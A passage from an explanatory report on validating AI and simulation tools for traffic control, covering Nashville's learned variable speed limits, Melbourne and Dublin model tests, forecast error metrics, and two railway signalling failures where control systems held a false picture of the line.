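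Some researchers want to use speed limits to dissolve stop-and-go waves, which can mean showing a limit well below the current speed of traffic. Because TDOT's control room required limits close to actual speeds, which are easier to explain to drivers, the signs mainly warn of congestion rather than prevent it.

### What the 98% figure measures

From 8 March to 8 September 2024 the system made 34,032,683 decisions. The researchers report that the policy acted without correction up to 98% of the time. The figure depends on which gantries and hours they count:

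| Direction | All gantries, all day | All gantries, peak hours | 70 mph gantries, all day | 70 mph gantries, peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3% | 78.4% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound | 87.4% | 84.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Most of the gap between all gantries and the 70 mph gantries is harmless. It arises because six gantries in each direction have a lower maximum, so the software has to correct the limit whenever the policy picks 70 mph for them on a clear road. The fall at peak hours matters more, because drivers need the warnings then.

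Long quiet periods raise the all-day figure. If 90% of decisions were made in light traffic and needed no correction, the fixed rules could overrule one in five of the rest and the figure would still be 98%. The figure also counts masked choices as the policy's own, even when the mask had removed the limit it would otherwise have picked. Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway* reported that the system still sometimes suggested illegal limits. The fixed rules are meant to stop these from reaching the road.

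The 98% figure is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation rarely breaks the agency's rules on a real motorway, but it does not measure safety. A controller that always showed 70 mph on an empty road would score 100%, and a speed limit can satisfy every rule and still appear too late for a driver to brake.

### Whether the warnings were right

The researchers tested the warnings more directly with 276 cameras that track vehicles on about four miles of the road. From this data, they reconstructed the speeds a driver would have encountered on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. If a driver's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30.

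The learned policy gave the correct warning in 88.6% of these cases, compared with 74.4% for the latest version of the earlier rule-based method, which ran alongside without controlling the signs. Of the learned policy's 30 mph warnings, 1.6% were false, about the same as for the older method. This comparison is the best evidence that the learned policy improved on what it replaced, although it comes from seven gantries in one direction of travel.

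When the researchers judged the policy with the same radar data it used to choose limits, its success rate rose to 98.0%, because the radar had missed some of the slow traffic and so some of the policy's failures. An agency without such cameras could easily have believed the higher figure. In a separate calculation, the team gave the policy camera data instead of radar data, and the success rate rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. Better sensors would prevent nearly half of the missed warnings without any change to the policy.

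When congestion formed unexpectedly, the policy lowered a speed limit on average less than a minute after the slowdown began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based method. The control room typically recorded an event more than nine minutes after it started.

### Crashes and speeds

The evidence on crashes is much weaker. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but the paper's own monthly figures do not show one:

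| Crashes per month | Year before the signs | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While limits were below the maximum | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While limits were at the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The researchers ran radar data from the year before through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have shown lower limits. The 26% appears to be the gap between the 14% fall and the 12% rise. That comparison makes some sense, since traffic grew by 6.6% and crashes also rose on two nearby motorways. But even the 14% fall, from about 221 crashes a year to 190, could be luck, because a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if crashes happen independently.

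The learned policy also controlled the signs for only the last 15 weeks of the year after, so most of the result is due to rule-based control. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes the 14% reduction in its headline to the AI-based system.

Castro and Barbour compare each phase separately with the same months in earlier years. Crashes fell by 18% in the signs' first three months of operation, by 1% under the first, rule-based version of the new software, and by 16% under the learned policy. In that last phase, rear-end collisions fell by 23% and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, but serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and the estimated cost of crashes rose by 14%. Castro and Barbour attribute the higher cost to the serious injuries, but three more such crashes,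 at $1.25 million each, account for less than $4 million of the $32 million increase.

An 18% fall before the new software arrived suggests that much of the benefit came from the signs. This is consistent with results from Virginia, where variable limits reduced the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026).

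Gu and Han (2025) evaluated the Nashville corridor separately in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) reports their finding that crashes fell by 18.1% after the signs went live, but secondary crashes fell by 13.8%, not 50%. Gu and Han put the corridor's return at $1.13 per dollar, while TDOT puts it at $4.98.

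TDOT's figure depends heavily on avoiding one fatal crash a year, which accounts for $13.2 million of the $29.8 million in annual crash savings. Without that saving, the return would fall to about $2.80. The estimate also covers signs, sensors and other traffic technology, so the AI-based software makes up only $5.8 million of the $74.5 million cost. The estimate excludes the cost of improvements to the roadway and the parallel roads.

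Under the learned policy, average speed fell from 62 to 61 mph eastbound and from 64 to 61 mph westbound. Castro and Barbour take this as a sign that drivers obeyed the limits, but traffic volume had grown by 8%, which would also lower speeds.

TDOT never switched the signs off for a comparison because it did not want to deprive the public of them. It could keep them on and alternate the learned and rule-based methods from week to week. At the rates above, though, it would take nearly seven years, or about 1,400 crashes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14% difference in crashes. The cameras could show much sooner whether drivers brake less sharply under one method than the other.

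### What operators can do

The system makes 67 decisions every 30 seconds, which would leave an operator less than half a second to review each one. Operators therefore control it mainly by setting conditions in advance, such as the maximum limits, and by watching for unusual behaviour.

Operators also use the system to find crashes, which its designers did not plan. When limits drop at an odd time or place, operators point a camera there and often find a crash before anyone has reported it. This helps, but it makes the control room more dependent on the radar. If a sensor misses a queue, drivers get no warning and operators get no cue to look. All the gantries share one policy, so a flaw in it could appear at many of them at once.

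Control-room software could alert operators to the decisions most likely to be wrong. The older, rule-based method can run in the background, so the software could raise an alert when its speed limits differ from the trained policy's by 20 mph or more for several minutes, or when the fixed rules correct the policy's limits at one gantry unusually often. Operators would also need a simple way to switch a stretch of road to the rule-based method while engineers look for the fault.

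TDOT's evidence about its operators is thin. Castro and Barbour treat a low share of changed or ignored suggestions as a success, but they give no count and infer the low share from an operator's remark that the suggestions were usually the expected ones. Of the four interviews they print, only one covers the time after the new software's launch, and its questions cover only the period up to 8 March 2024, the day the learned policy took over. A low rate of changes could also result from automation bias.

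The policy had made 70 million decisions by its first anniversary in March 2025, according to Gigax's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. The road may soon have toll lanes. The Duck's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026) reports that the state and a private partner reached a commercial agreement for them on 30 September. The current system averages speeds across all lanes and shows the same limit over each. If it included the toll lanes, and traffic there moved at 65 mph beside a queue moving at 25 mph, the policy might not detect the queue from the average speed.

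## Melbourne and Dublin: testing a model before operators rely on it

The Nashville researchers could check their speed limits against cameras that tracked individual vehicles. Few control rooms have such data, but all of them need to know how far to trust a model before it affects traffic. A Melbourne study tested a learned traffic forecast, and a Dublin study tested a motorway simulation. Both reported good results, but both used a simulator in place of the real road.

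### Forecasts for a simulated Melbourne

The University of Melbourne and Cubic Transportation Systems, a supplier of traffic management software, worked together on the Melbourne project with funding from the Australian research centre iMOVE. In *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance*, Sarvi, Asadi and colleagues (2025) combined vehicle counts from SCATS, which controls the city's traffic signals, with speeds from the navigation company TomTom.

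The report compares two kinds of neural network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes readings in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. The Informer is a newer design for long series. The LSTM was more accurate up to 15 minutes ahead and the Informer from 30 minutes, but the report has no table of errors for each forecast horizon, so operators can't tell how quickly either model's forecasts get worse as they look further ahead.

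The LSTM uses the past hour of traffic in four 15-minute steps, along with the day, the time and the speed on an empty road, to forecast the next hour in the same steps. It handles each sensor separately, so a queue growing towards a sensor from the next junction does not affect the forecast there until the queue reaches the sensor.

The team trained the LSTM on real data and then tested it on traffic from a model of 28 signalised junctions in VISSIM, a microscopic simulator. They ran 36 scenarios with changes to signal timings or speed limits at one junction, along one corridor or along two. They used some of these scenarios to test the forecasts.

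The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction:

mean absolute error = average of |forecast − actual value|

If the actual speeds are 30 and 40 km/h and the forecasts are 34 and 38 km/h, the errors are 4 and 2 km/h, so the mean absolute error is 3 km/h. The table shows some of the results, with counts in vehicles per quarter-hour.

| Simulated period | Speed error, next hour (km/h) | Speed error, 15 minutes ahead (km/h) | Count error, next hour | Count error, 15 minutes ahead |
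|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning peak, no change | 5.97 | 4.40 | 32.0 | 24.9 |
| Morning peak, fixed signal timings on two corridors | 7.88 | 5.84 | 42.8 | 31.4 |
| Morning peak, 80 km/h limit on the busier corridor | 5.49 | 4.46 | 29.3 | 24.3 |
| Late evening, no change | 6.37 | 5.12 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Late evening, fixed signal timings on two corridors | 7.39 | 5.96 | 13.7 | 11.4 |

Absolute errors are hard to compare between busy and quiet periods, so engineers also use the percentage error:

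percentage error = 100 × |forecast − actual value| / actual value

The count error for the next hour is less than half as large in the late evening as in the morning peak, but in both periods it is 22% to 23% of the average count. The speed error in the morning peak is about 27% of the average speed, which was only 22 km/h.

For the 15-minute columns, the researchers gave the model the actual traffic data every 15 minutes. They present this as the better forecasting strategy, and it reduced the speed error in the ordinary morning peak by 26%. But much of that gain may come from forecasting 15 minutes ahead instead of up to 60. An operator who has to decide at 9:00 whether to divert traffic until 10:00 can use only the longer forecast.

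The largest errors came when the team switched the signals on two corridors from traffic-responsive to fixed timings. The speed error in the morning peak then rose by about a third. The LSTM has no input for the signal plan, so at 9:00 it produces the same forecast whichever plan is about to start. It can warn an operator of congestion but can't help them choose between plans, although Sarvi and colleagues say that the model's speed, 70 microseconds per prediction, allows "rapid assessment of traffic conditions under diverse control strategies".

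### What "validated" means in Melbourne

Sarvi and colleagues call the outcome a "validated framework" and recommend adding the LSTM to existing control-room software. "Validated" here means that they compared the LSTM's forecasts with VISSIM's output, which they call the ground truth, under a range of interventions. iMOVE likewise describes the aim as validating a virtual traffic management centre.

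This is a reasonable early test, because a simulator lets researchers change the signals without disrupting a city. The test does not show how well the forecasts match later traffic on Melbourne's streets. The model was trained on real traffic but tested on simulated traffic, so the errors reflect both weaknesses in the forecast and differences between VISSIM and the city. The report gives no comparison of simulated and measured speeds that would separate the two.

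The report's summary also mentions tests with incidents and road closures, but none of the 36 scenarios includes either. A control room in Melbourne would still need to test how accurate the forecasts are after a crash.

### A consistent error in Dublin

*A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (Wang, Fennell and colleagues, 2025) models 7 km of Dublin's M50 motorway to estimate emissions from conventional cars and energy use by electric ones. It uses SUMO, an open-source microscopic simulator. By the authors' measure, the model's average speeds were 93.1% accurate and its trip lengths 97.1%.

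The model underestimated speed and overestimated trip length in every test interval. Wang and colleagues suggest that SUMO's default settings make simulated drivers too cautious when they follow other cars and change lanes. Vehicle counts matched well, but the simulation released vehicles at the observed rate, so the match mainly confirmed that the input had worked.

A validation report should give the mean signed error, which keeps each error's plus or minus sign, as well as the mean absolute error, which can't show whether all the estimated speeds were too low. Suppose traffic moves at 100 km/h in four periods. One model estimates 93, 107, 93 and 107 km/h, and another estimates 93 km/h every time. Both have a mean absolute error of 7 km/h, but the mean signed error is zero for the first model and −7 km/h for the second.

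A consistent error is easy to correct once engineers notice it, but until then it can bias every decision in the same direction. Suppose a motorway trip really takes 20 minutes and the parallel road takes 21. A model that underestimates motorway speed by 6.9% puts the motorway trip at 21.5 minutes. If it estimates the parallel road correctly, it recommends a diversion that adds a minute to each driver's trip.

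The 93.1% also depends on the researchers' "physical twin", which stood in for the motorway. They write of real-world data but explain that this twin was itself a SUMO simulation, built from sensor data for 2012 to 2019 that they reorganised into one representative day. A test on such a day is unlikely to show how the model would perform during a particular crash or storm.

In *Digital twin-enabled AI for sustainable traffic management*, Abdallah and Alghamdi (2026) also worked only in simulation. They built a digital twin on SUMO, tested their signal control system in SUMO and reported 15% lower carbon dioxide emissions. If SUMO's simulated drivers behave unrealistically, the twin and the test can share the same error, as in the Dallas evaluation.

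### The GEH statistic and official criteria

For traffic counts, engineers often use the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers. It combines the absolute and the percentage error:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

where M is the modelled flow and C the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If a model shows 1,200 vehicles and the detector counts 1,000, then

GEH = √(2 × 200² / 2,200) ≈ 6.0

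This exceeds the usual limit of 5. On a quiet road with a modelled flow of 120 and a count of 100, the error is also 20%, but the GEH is only 1.9. The difference is reasonable because 20 extra vehicles an hour rarely matter, while 200 may cause a queue.

The limit applies only to hourly flows. Over a quarter of an hour, the flows in the first example become 300 and 250, and the GEH falls to 3.0 although the model is just as wrong. The statistic also ignores whether the modelled flow is too high or too low, so it would not reveal that a model overestimates the flow on every road.

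In the UK, engineers follow the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026). In the US, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) revised its guidance on microscopic simulation in 2019. The Texas transport department's *13.5.2 Acceptability Criteria* requires the 2019 method for projects under FHWA and also lists limits based on the earlier guidance.

| Guidance | Comparison | Limit |
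|---|---|---|
| UK, general road models | Hourly flows | GEH below 5 in more than 85% of cases, or within 15% for counts of 700 to 2,700 |
| UK, general road models | Journey times | Within 15%, or one minute if that is more, on over 85% of routes |
| UK, microscopic simulation | Journey times | Within 15% and within 60 seconds |
| Texas, earlier method | Hourly flows per lane | GEH below 3 on state roads, and below 5 on at least 85% of local road segments |
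| US, 2019 method | Travel times, flows or other measures through the day | 95% of results within about two standard deviations of a representative day, and two-thirds within one |

Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019), which sets out the federal method, replaces the "average" day with a range of travel conditions. Engineers sort days into groups, such as normal, bad-weather and incident days, and calibrate the model to one real day from each group. TxDOT's *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* recommends sorting at least 100 days of data.

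The federal method also limits consistent errors. The mean absolute error can be at most the typical difference between the representative day and similar days, while the average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, can be at most a third of that. If travel times on similar days typically differ from the representative day's by three minutes, a model can be wrong by three minutes on average, but by only one minute if it always errs in the same direction, as Dublin's did.

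These criteria are for planning models, which engineers use to compare designs for a road or junction. The UK guidance mainly covers models of average conditions over a period, often an hour. The Department for Transport warns that a model can be unfit for its purpose even if it meets the criteria, and may still be usable if it misses some of them. The Department judges a model by whether engineers can draw robust conclusions from the output.

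The federal limits can also be too loose for choosing a response. On a route that takes 20 minutes with a standard deviation of five, the band of two standard deviations runs from about 10 to 30 minutes. A model could stay within that band and still be too inaccurate to judge a diversion that saves three minutes.

Meeting any of these limits proves little if the engineers calibrated the model on the same data. FHWA notes that without independent data, calibration and validation become a single task.

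### Ordinary days flatter a forecast

Incidents are rare, so they have little effect on an average taken over all hours. Suppose a forecast has an error of 5% in 95 ordinary hours and 60% in five hours with incidents. The average error is

(95 × 5% + 5 × 60%) / 100 = 7.75%

A supplier could truthfully advertise an error below 8% for a forecast that is nearly useless after a crash. A control room should therefore ask for results from incidents alone, broken down by how far ahead the forecast looks and by time since the incident began.

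Research on machine-learning forecasts supports this separation. *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025) reports that existing methods work well for regular patterns but struggle with accidents, which can raise travel times by 37% to 43%. In *Arterial Network Traffic State Prediction with Connected Vehicle Data* (2026), errors were larger for forecasts further ahead and in abnormal traffic. Adding a component trained for abnormal conditions reduced queue forecast errors by 12.5% in abnormal traffic and 18.9% in normal traffic.

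The percentage error can also be lower during incidents even when the forecast is no better. Saroj, Myers and Niu (2026), in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, trained a model on simulated traffic in Nashville, including mornings with a blocked lane. Its error was 9.67% of total travel time overall but 6.45% during incidents. Longer trips alone can cause this, since a two-minute error is 10% of a 20-minute trip but 5% of a 40-minute one. Results for incidents should therefore include the error in minutes.

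The choice of test data also affected the Nashville results. The researchers cut each simulation into overlapping periods and assigned them at random to training and testing. Consecutive periods shared 14 of their 15 minutes of input, so the model had trained on data very similar to the test data. Saroj and colleagues acknowledge that this made the results look better.

In a stricter test, with blocked lanes at 30 locations left out of training, the error rose to 13.62%. A control room should likewise keep whole incidents and some locations out of training, because the next serious crash may happen somewhere new.

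### Baselines, uncertainty and missing sensors

An error figure means little without a simple forecast to compare it with. One such baseline assumes that conditions stay as they are, and another uses the usual traffic for that day and time. The improvement over a baseline is

improvement = 100 × (1 − model's error / baseline's error)

If the baseline is wrong by 8 km/h on average and the model by 6, the improvement is 25%. A result of zero or below means the control room could do as well without the model.

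A simple baseline can be hard to beat after a crash. If two lanes stay shut for 40 minutes and traffic moves at 20 km/h throughout, a forecast that assumes no change will be exactly right for most of that time. A learned model may instead predict a recovery at 9:30 because the morning queue usually clears then. The Melbourne report compares two learned models and two ways of supplying them with data, but it does not include a simple baseline.

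Operators also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. "A delay of 20 minutes, with an 80% chance of 15 to 30" is more useful to them than "20 minutes", provided that the delay falls within the stated range about 80% of the time. The range must also be narrow enough to help, since a range of zero to two hours would nearly always be right but would be useless to an operator.

Engineers should check these ranges separately for incidents. If the ranges are right in 82% of ordinary hours but only 42% of incident hours, and incidents make up 5% of all hours, the overall figure is still 80%. The check also needs enough incidents. If the 80% claim is true for incidents, an engineer who examines 20 separate ones would expect about 16 correct ranges, though 13 or 14 would not be surprising. Twelve or fewer would occur only about 3% of the time, and would be good evidence that the ranges are too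 narrow.

To test how the model performs when sensors fail, engineers can replay recorded incidents and remove some of the data. They should remove single detectors at random, then all the detectors around the crash at once, as could happen if a roadside cabinet lost power. They should also simulate detectors that keep repeating an old reading, and check whether the software rejects correct readings that look like faults, as San Diego's did.

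The Dublin researchers tested their model with partial information, mainly by withholding details about the vehicles, such as their emission class. That suits a study of emissions, but a control room would also need to know how the speed estimates change when the loop detectors beside an incident fail.

### Ranking the possible responses

An operator who has to choose between two plans mainly needs the model to rank them correctly. A model with large errors can do this better than one with small errors. Suppose plan A would cause 100 hours of delay and plan B 110. One model forecasts 130 and 143 hours, which is 30% too high for both, but it correctly ranks A as the better plan. Another forecasts 106 and 104, which is much closer, but it ranks B as better.

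Random variation in a simulation can also determine how the options rank. Saroj and colleagues found that simulated travel times differed by 7.4% between runs under identical conditions because the program used different random numbers. The Department for Transport therefore asks modellers to run a microscopic simulation enough times to distinguish between the options.

The Melbourne report gives one average speed for each signal setting, with no range from repeated runs. Sarvi and colleagues conclude that extending longer green times from one corridor to two produced a "36.84% greater improvement" in speed, but the average speeds were 22.52 and 22.53 km/h. A difference of 0.01 km/h in one simulated morning is no reason to prefer either plan, and another run could easily reverse it.

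### When the road changes

A model that passes every test can still become less accurate as travel patterns, roads or sensors change, which is called model drift. A new housing estate adds trips, a new signal plan moves a queue, and a replacement detector may count differently. The fixed signal timings in Melbourne showed this on a small scale, as the forecasting error rose as soon as the signals stopped working as they had in the training data.

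Sarvi and colleagues recommend regular retraining with recent data. This can correct the drift, but the new model may perform worse in situations that the old one handled well. If the latest six months of data include few serious crashes, for example, the retrained model may be better on ordinary mornings but worse after a crash. Engineers should keep a fixed set of past incidents and test every new version on it before replacing the old one. They should replace any incident that changes to the road have made irrelevant.

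Between versions, the control room can track the average signed error at each sensor. If a forecast used to be too high as often as too low and then runs 5 km/h too high for three weeks, something has probably changed, even if the overall error still looks acceptable.

Models for control rooms also have to work outside the busy periods that planners usually study. PATREC, a transport research centre in Western Australia, is developing calibration methods meant to keep live models accurate at any hour of any day. It plans to test them in a pilot of Aimsun's live simulation.

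### From simulation to shadow mode

Testing in stages lets engineers find most faults before they affect drivers. In a simulation, engineers can block any lane at any time and know exactly what happened. They can also simulate the same morning with and without the blocked lane, as Saroj and colleagues did, to measure the delay it causes. The Swedish project described in KTH's *T-Twin* is at the simulation stage. Until 2028, researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, will be using a model of the city's Södra länken corridor to test variable speed limits together with coordinated signals. They also plan to work out how to connect the system to Sweden's traffic management.

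The next stage connects the software to real equipment, such as a signal controller in a laboratory, while a simulator still supplies the traffic. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing, and Bagabaldo and Hackl describe its use in research systems for junctions. It can reveal problems that a simulation alone would miss. For example, a controller may reject a plan because it leaves pedestrians too little time to cross, or carry out a command so late that the next forecast starts from the wrong signal timings.

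In shadow mode, the software has to cope with broken detectors, late messages and real incidents, but its recommendations pose no risk to drivers because operators don't use them. Engineers can record each forecast when the software makes it and compare it with what happens later, so nobody can adjust the model to fit the outcome.

But shadow mode cannot show the effect of an action that nobody takes. Suppose the software forecasts a delay of 40 minutes if operators do nothing and 25 minutes with a diversion. The operator leaves the signs unchanged, and the delay turns out to be 41 minutes. The do-nothing forecast was within a minute of the actual delay, but nobody knows whether the diversion would have led to a delay of 25, 35 or 50 minutes. If the operator had chosen the diversion, engineers could have checked only the diversion forecast, as in San Diego.

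Shadow mode also leaves out how drivers respond to the system. If the system's advice had moved 500 vehicles to the parallel road, the next forecast would have started with a shorter queue on the motorway and more traffic on the parallel road. The software might then have sent drivers back to the motorway, and diverted them again a few minutes later. A simulation that reacts to the software's commands can reveal such swings, but only if the simulated drivers respond to signs much as real drivers do.

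The first live use should therefore be small and easy to reverse. A control room could start with one diversion route, at times when an operator is free to watch it, and agree in advance which results would end the trial. Randomising the trial, as outlined earlier, would let the control room begin to measure the diversion's effects.

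## Two railway failures in which the control system held a false picture

One of the railway systems described here sent speed limits to trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, and the other kept trains apart on the Washington Metro. Neither used AI, and nobody called them digital twins, but like a digital twin, each depended on an electronic picture of the railway that live data were supposed to keep correct. In both cases the picture became wrong and nobody in the control room noticed. In Wales a train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction, without an accident. In Washington two trains collided and nine people died.

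### The restart that erased the speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the Welsh coast. Since 2011 a computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, has sent each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. Both appear on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces the limit. There are no signals beside the track.

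In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. For example, a train that comes into view 200 metres from a crossing reaches it in 24 seconds at 30 km/h but in only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

Signallers entered these restrictions at a terminal, and a server stored them and passed them to the radio block centre. The block centre kept them in memory that a restart erased, so the server had to send them again after every restart. Restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year because the software was designed to restart when it encountered conflicting data. One such restart happened just after 11 pm on 19 October 2017.

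The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) had the supplier build a replica of the system to find out what went wrong. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the failure to one part of the server's software. The server ran several small programs, known as threads, side by side. One exchanged data with the block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. The "Operation thread" connected these two. It passed on the restrictions, compared the block centre's data with what the signallers had entered, and sent any changes to the terminal.

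The Operation thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in the server's database. The other two threads still exchanged messages with the block centre and the terminal every half second, so the alarms for a broken connection did not go off. No alarm monitored the Operation thread.

The restart therefore wiped the restrictions from the block centre, and the server did not send them again. The terminal received no changes, so it kept the data from before the restart:

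| Where the restrictions were recorded | Before the restart | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Printed list beside the terminal | Seven | Seven |
| Signallers' terminal | Seven, with green flags | Seven, with green flags |
| Radio block centre | Seven | None |
| Data sent to trains | Seven | None |

Before releasing the system after a restart, signallers had to compare the terminal with the printed list, and the two matched. The software should also have disabled the release button if the block centre's data were wrong, but the fault left the button working. Trains started moving again at about 11:19 pm.

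There were two small clues. Normally, after a restart, the flags on the terminal turned red, disappeared and came back one at a time. This time they all came back together, already green, but signallers had no instruction to watch for this. The server also briefly displayed an error message on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The user manual did not mention the message, so staff who saw it would probably not have understood it.

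### How a driver found the fault

Passenger trains began running at 7:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers to cross the affected section reported nothing unusual. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through the restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), the driver then mentioned to the signaller that the speed on the cab screen did not reflect the restrictions.

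The weekly notices that drivers had to read also listed the speed restrictions, and they did not depend on the faulty server. This restriction had been in place since 2014. But the notices were a weak safeguard, since three drivers had already passed without reporting the problem. RAIB points out that staff rely heavily on the speed shown in the cab, and that this may override what they remember from the notices.

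A technician then restarted the block centre several times. During one of these attempts, the terminal again showed green flags although a test train received no restrictions. The system worked only after staff had cleared the database and typed the restrictions in by hand. Staff used another test train to confirm that the restrictions appeared in the cab, and normal service resumed at 3:50 pm. In the process, staff lost the logs and database entries that could have proved the cause, so RAIB calls the corrupted database only the probable cause.

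### Why the signallers' check was not independent

The European specification required the system to keep trains within their speed limits at the highest of four safety levels. That level allows about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The server met only the second level. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

For that to work, the terminal had to get its information by a different route from the one that sent the restrictions. Suppose that sending the restrictions fails after one restart in 1,000, and that the display independently fails to show this one time in 1,000. Both would fail together once in a million restarts, or about once in 91,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If a single fault causes both failures, they happen together about once in 91 years, and the signallers' check cannot reveal the problem, however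 carefully they do it.

The written requirements specified that the terminal must always show the restrictions held by the block centre, but not that the data had to take a separate path. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and its engineers in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that separate paths were needed. The hazard analysis did not cover the shared thread, and the display test did not include a stopped thread.

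The people who approved the system relied partly on work for a French high-speed line that was still being designed and was to use a similar server. Before that line opened, its engineers moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo did not make the same change in Wales because it thought the signallers' check was enough.

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, had asked for proof that someone had fully assessed the original server, but then accepted the French railway SNCF's review of the unfinished design. Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the documents without finding the problem. Each of these checks relied partly on someone else's, just as the signallers' check relied on the server.

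### What changed on the Cambrian line

Following the incident, staff at Machynlleth had to re-enter every restriction by hand and run a test train after each restart. They later replaced this procedure with a second, deliberate restart, during which they check that the restrictions load correctly and verify the result with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving the restrictions. In March 2019 a software update removed the cause of the type of restart that had exposed the fault.

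RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to set clear procedures for buying safety-critical software, to share lessons from software failures, and to preserve the data that investigators need. It asked Hitachi STS, which had taken over Ansaldo STS, to review how it designs and tests such software. It also asked Hitachi for a technical solution to ensure that the block centre held the correct restrictions after a restart, so that safety no longer depended on staff procedures.

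The last of these took years. A letter from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020), listed the review by Hitachi as implemented and the other four recommendations as still in progress. Stewart (2024), in a document with the same title, listed the technical solution as "Closed", more than six years after the incident.

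### How a track circuit detects a train

The Washington Metro divides its track into about 3,000 electrical sections, called track circuits. A transmitter sends a coded signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. If the signal arrives with the right code and enough strength, a relay switches on and the system records the section as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver. The relay then switches off, and the system records the section as occupied.

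This design is meant to be fail-safe, meaning a fault should leave the system in a safe condition. If a cable breaks or the transmitter loses power, no signal arrives and the system treats the section as occupied, which stops trains needlessly but prevents a collision.

On the section near Fort Totten station where the trains collided, the equipment produced a false "vacant" signal. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that an amplifier in the transmitter generated unwanted pulses, which travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, bypassing the rails. The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay on even when a train was in the section.

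The fault began to affect train detection on 17 June 2009, five days before the collision, when a crew replaced a component beside the track and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train. In later tests, the pulses did not hide trains at 30% or 60% power, so a test at another setting could have failed to reveal the fault.

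For five days the fault caused no accident because the trains kept moving. Automatic control sends speed commands only to sections that it records as occupied, so a train entering the faulty section lost its command and its permitted speed fell to zero. The train started to brake but rolled into the next section, where the system detected it again. Train operators, who sit in the cab and supervise the automatic driving, often saw brief losses of speed commands in ordinary traffic, and none reported the losses in the faulty section.

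### The collision near Fort Totten

On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely. Its operator was driving manually and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. When the speed command disappeared, the train was moving too slowly to roll out of the 738-foot section and stopped entirely inside it.

Train 112 was running behind train 214 in automatic mode. The control system first stopped train 112 because it could still detect train 214. It then lost train 214 and, 39 seconds after the stop command, commanded train 112 to accelerate to 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train 214 from train 112's operator, who pressed the emergency brake once it came into view but had too little time to stop. The trains collided 48 seconds after the command to accelerate, at 44 mph or more.

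The operator of train 112 and eight passengers died, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital. When investigators examined the equipment, the relay still showed the section as vacant, although both wrecked trains were on it.

Train 214 stopped because it received no speed command. Stopping is normally the right response to lost data, but it was safe only if the system also held back the train behind, and the system had no record that train 214 was there.

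The NTSB found that the operator of train 112 at first had no reason to suspect a fault. She had told passengers there was a train ahead, and when her own train began to move again, she would have assumed the other had left. Automation bias would have been hard to avoid here, because the automatic system behaved as it did on any busy afternoon.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

The operations control centre had software that looked for faulty track circuits. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for sections that appeared occupied with no train nearby, and about 3,000 for sections that appeared vacant when the pattern of occupied sections suggested a train was there. That is one alarm every 76 seconds on average, and about 100 circuits caused most of the alarms.

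The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, had classed these alarms as "minor". If a controller did not respond within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged the alarm and deleted it. An icon marked the faulty circuit on the main display but disappeared whenever the circuit seemed to work again. The faulty circuit near Fort Totten had been producing alarms for five days. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision, because the number of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" them.

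The software also deleted a train from the display, without an alarm, if every sign of it vanished for 30 seconds. The rule was meant to clear "ghost trains", nonexistent trains that faulty circuits often created, and it removed more than 1,000 of them a week. A real train that stopped in a section with the Fort Totten fault could disappear under the same rule.

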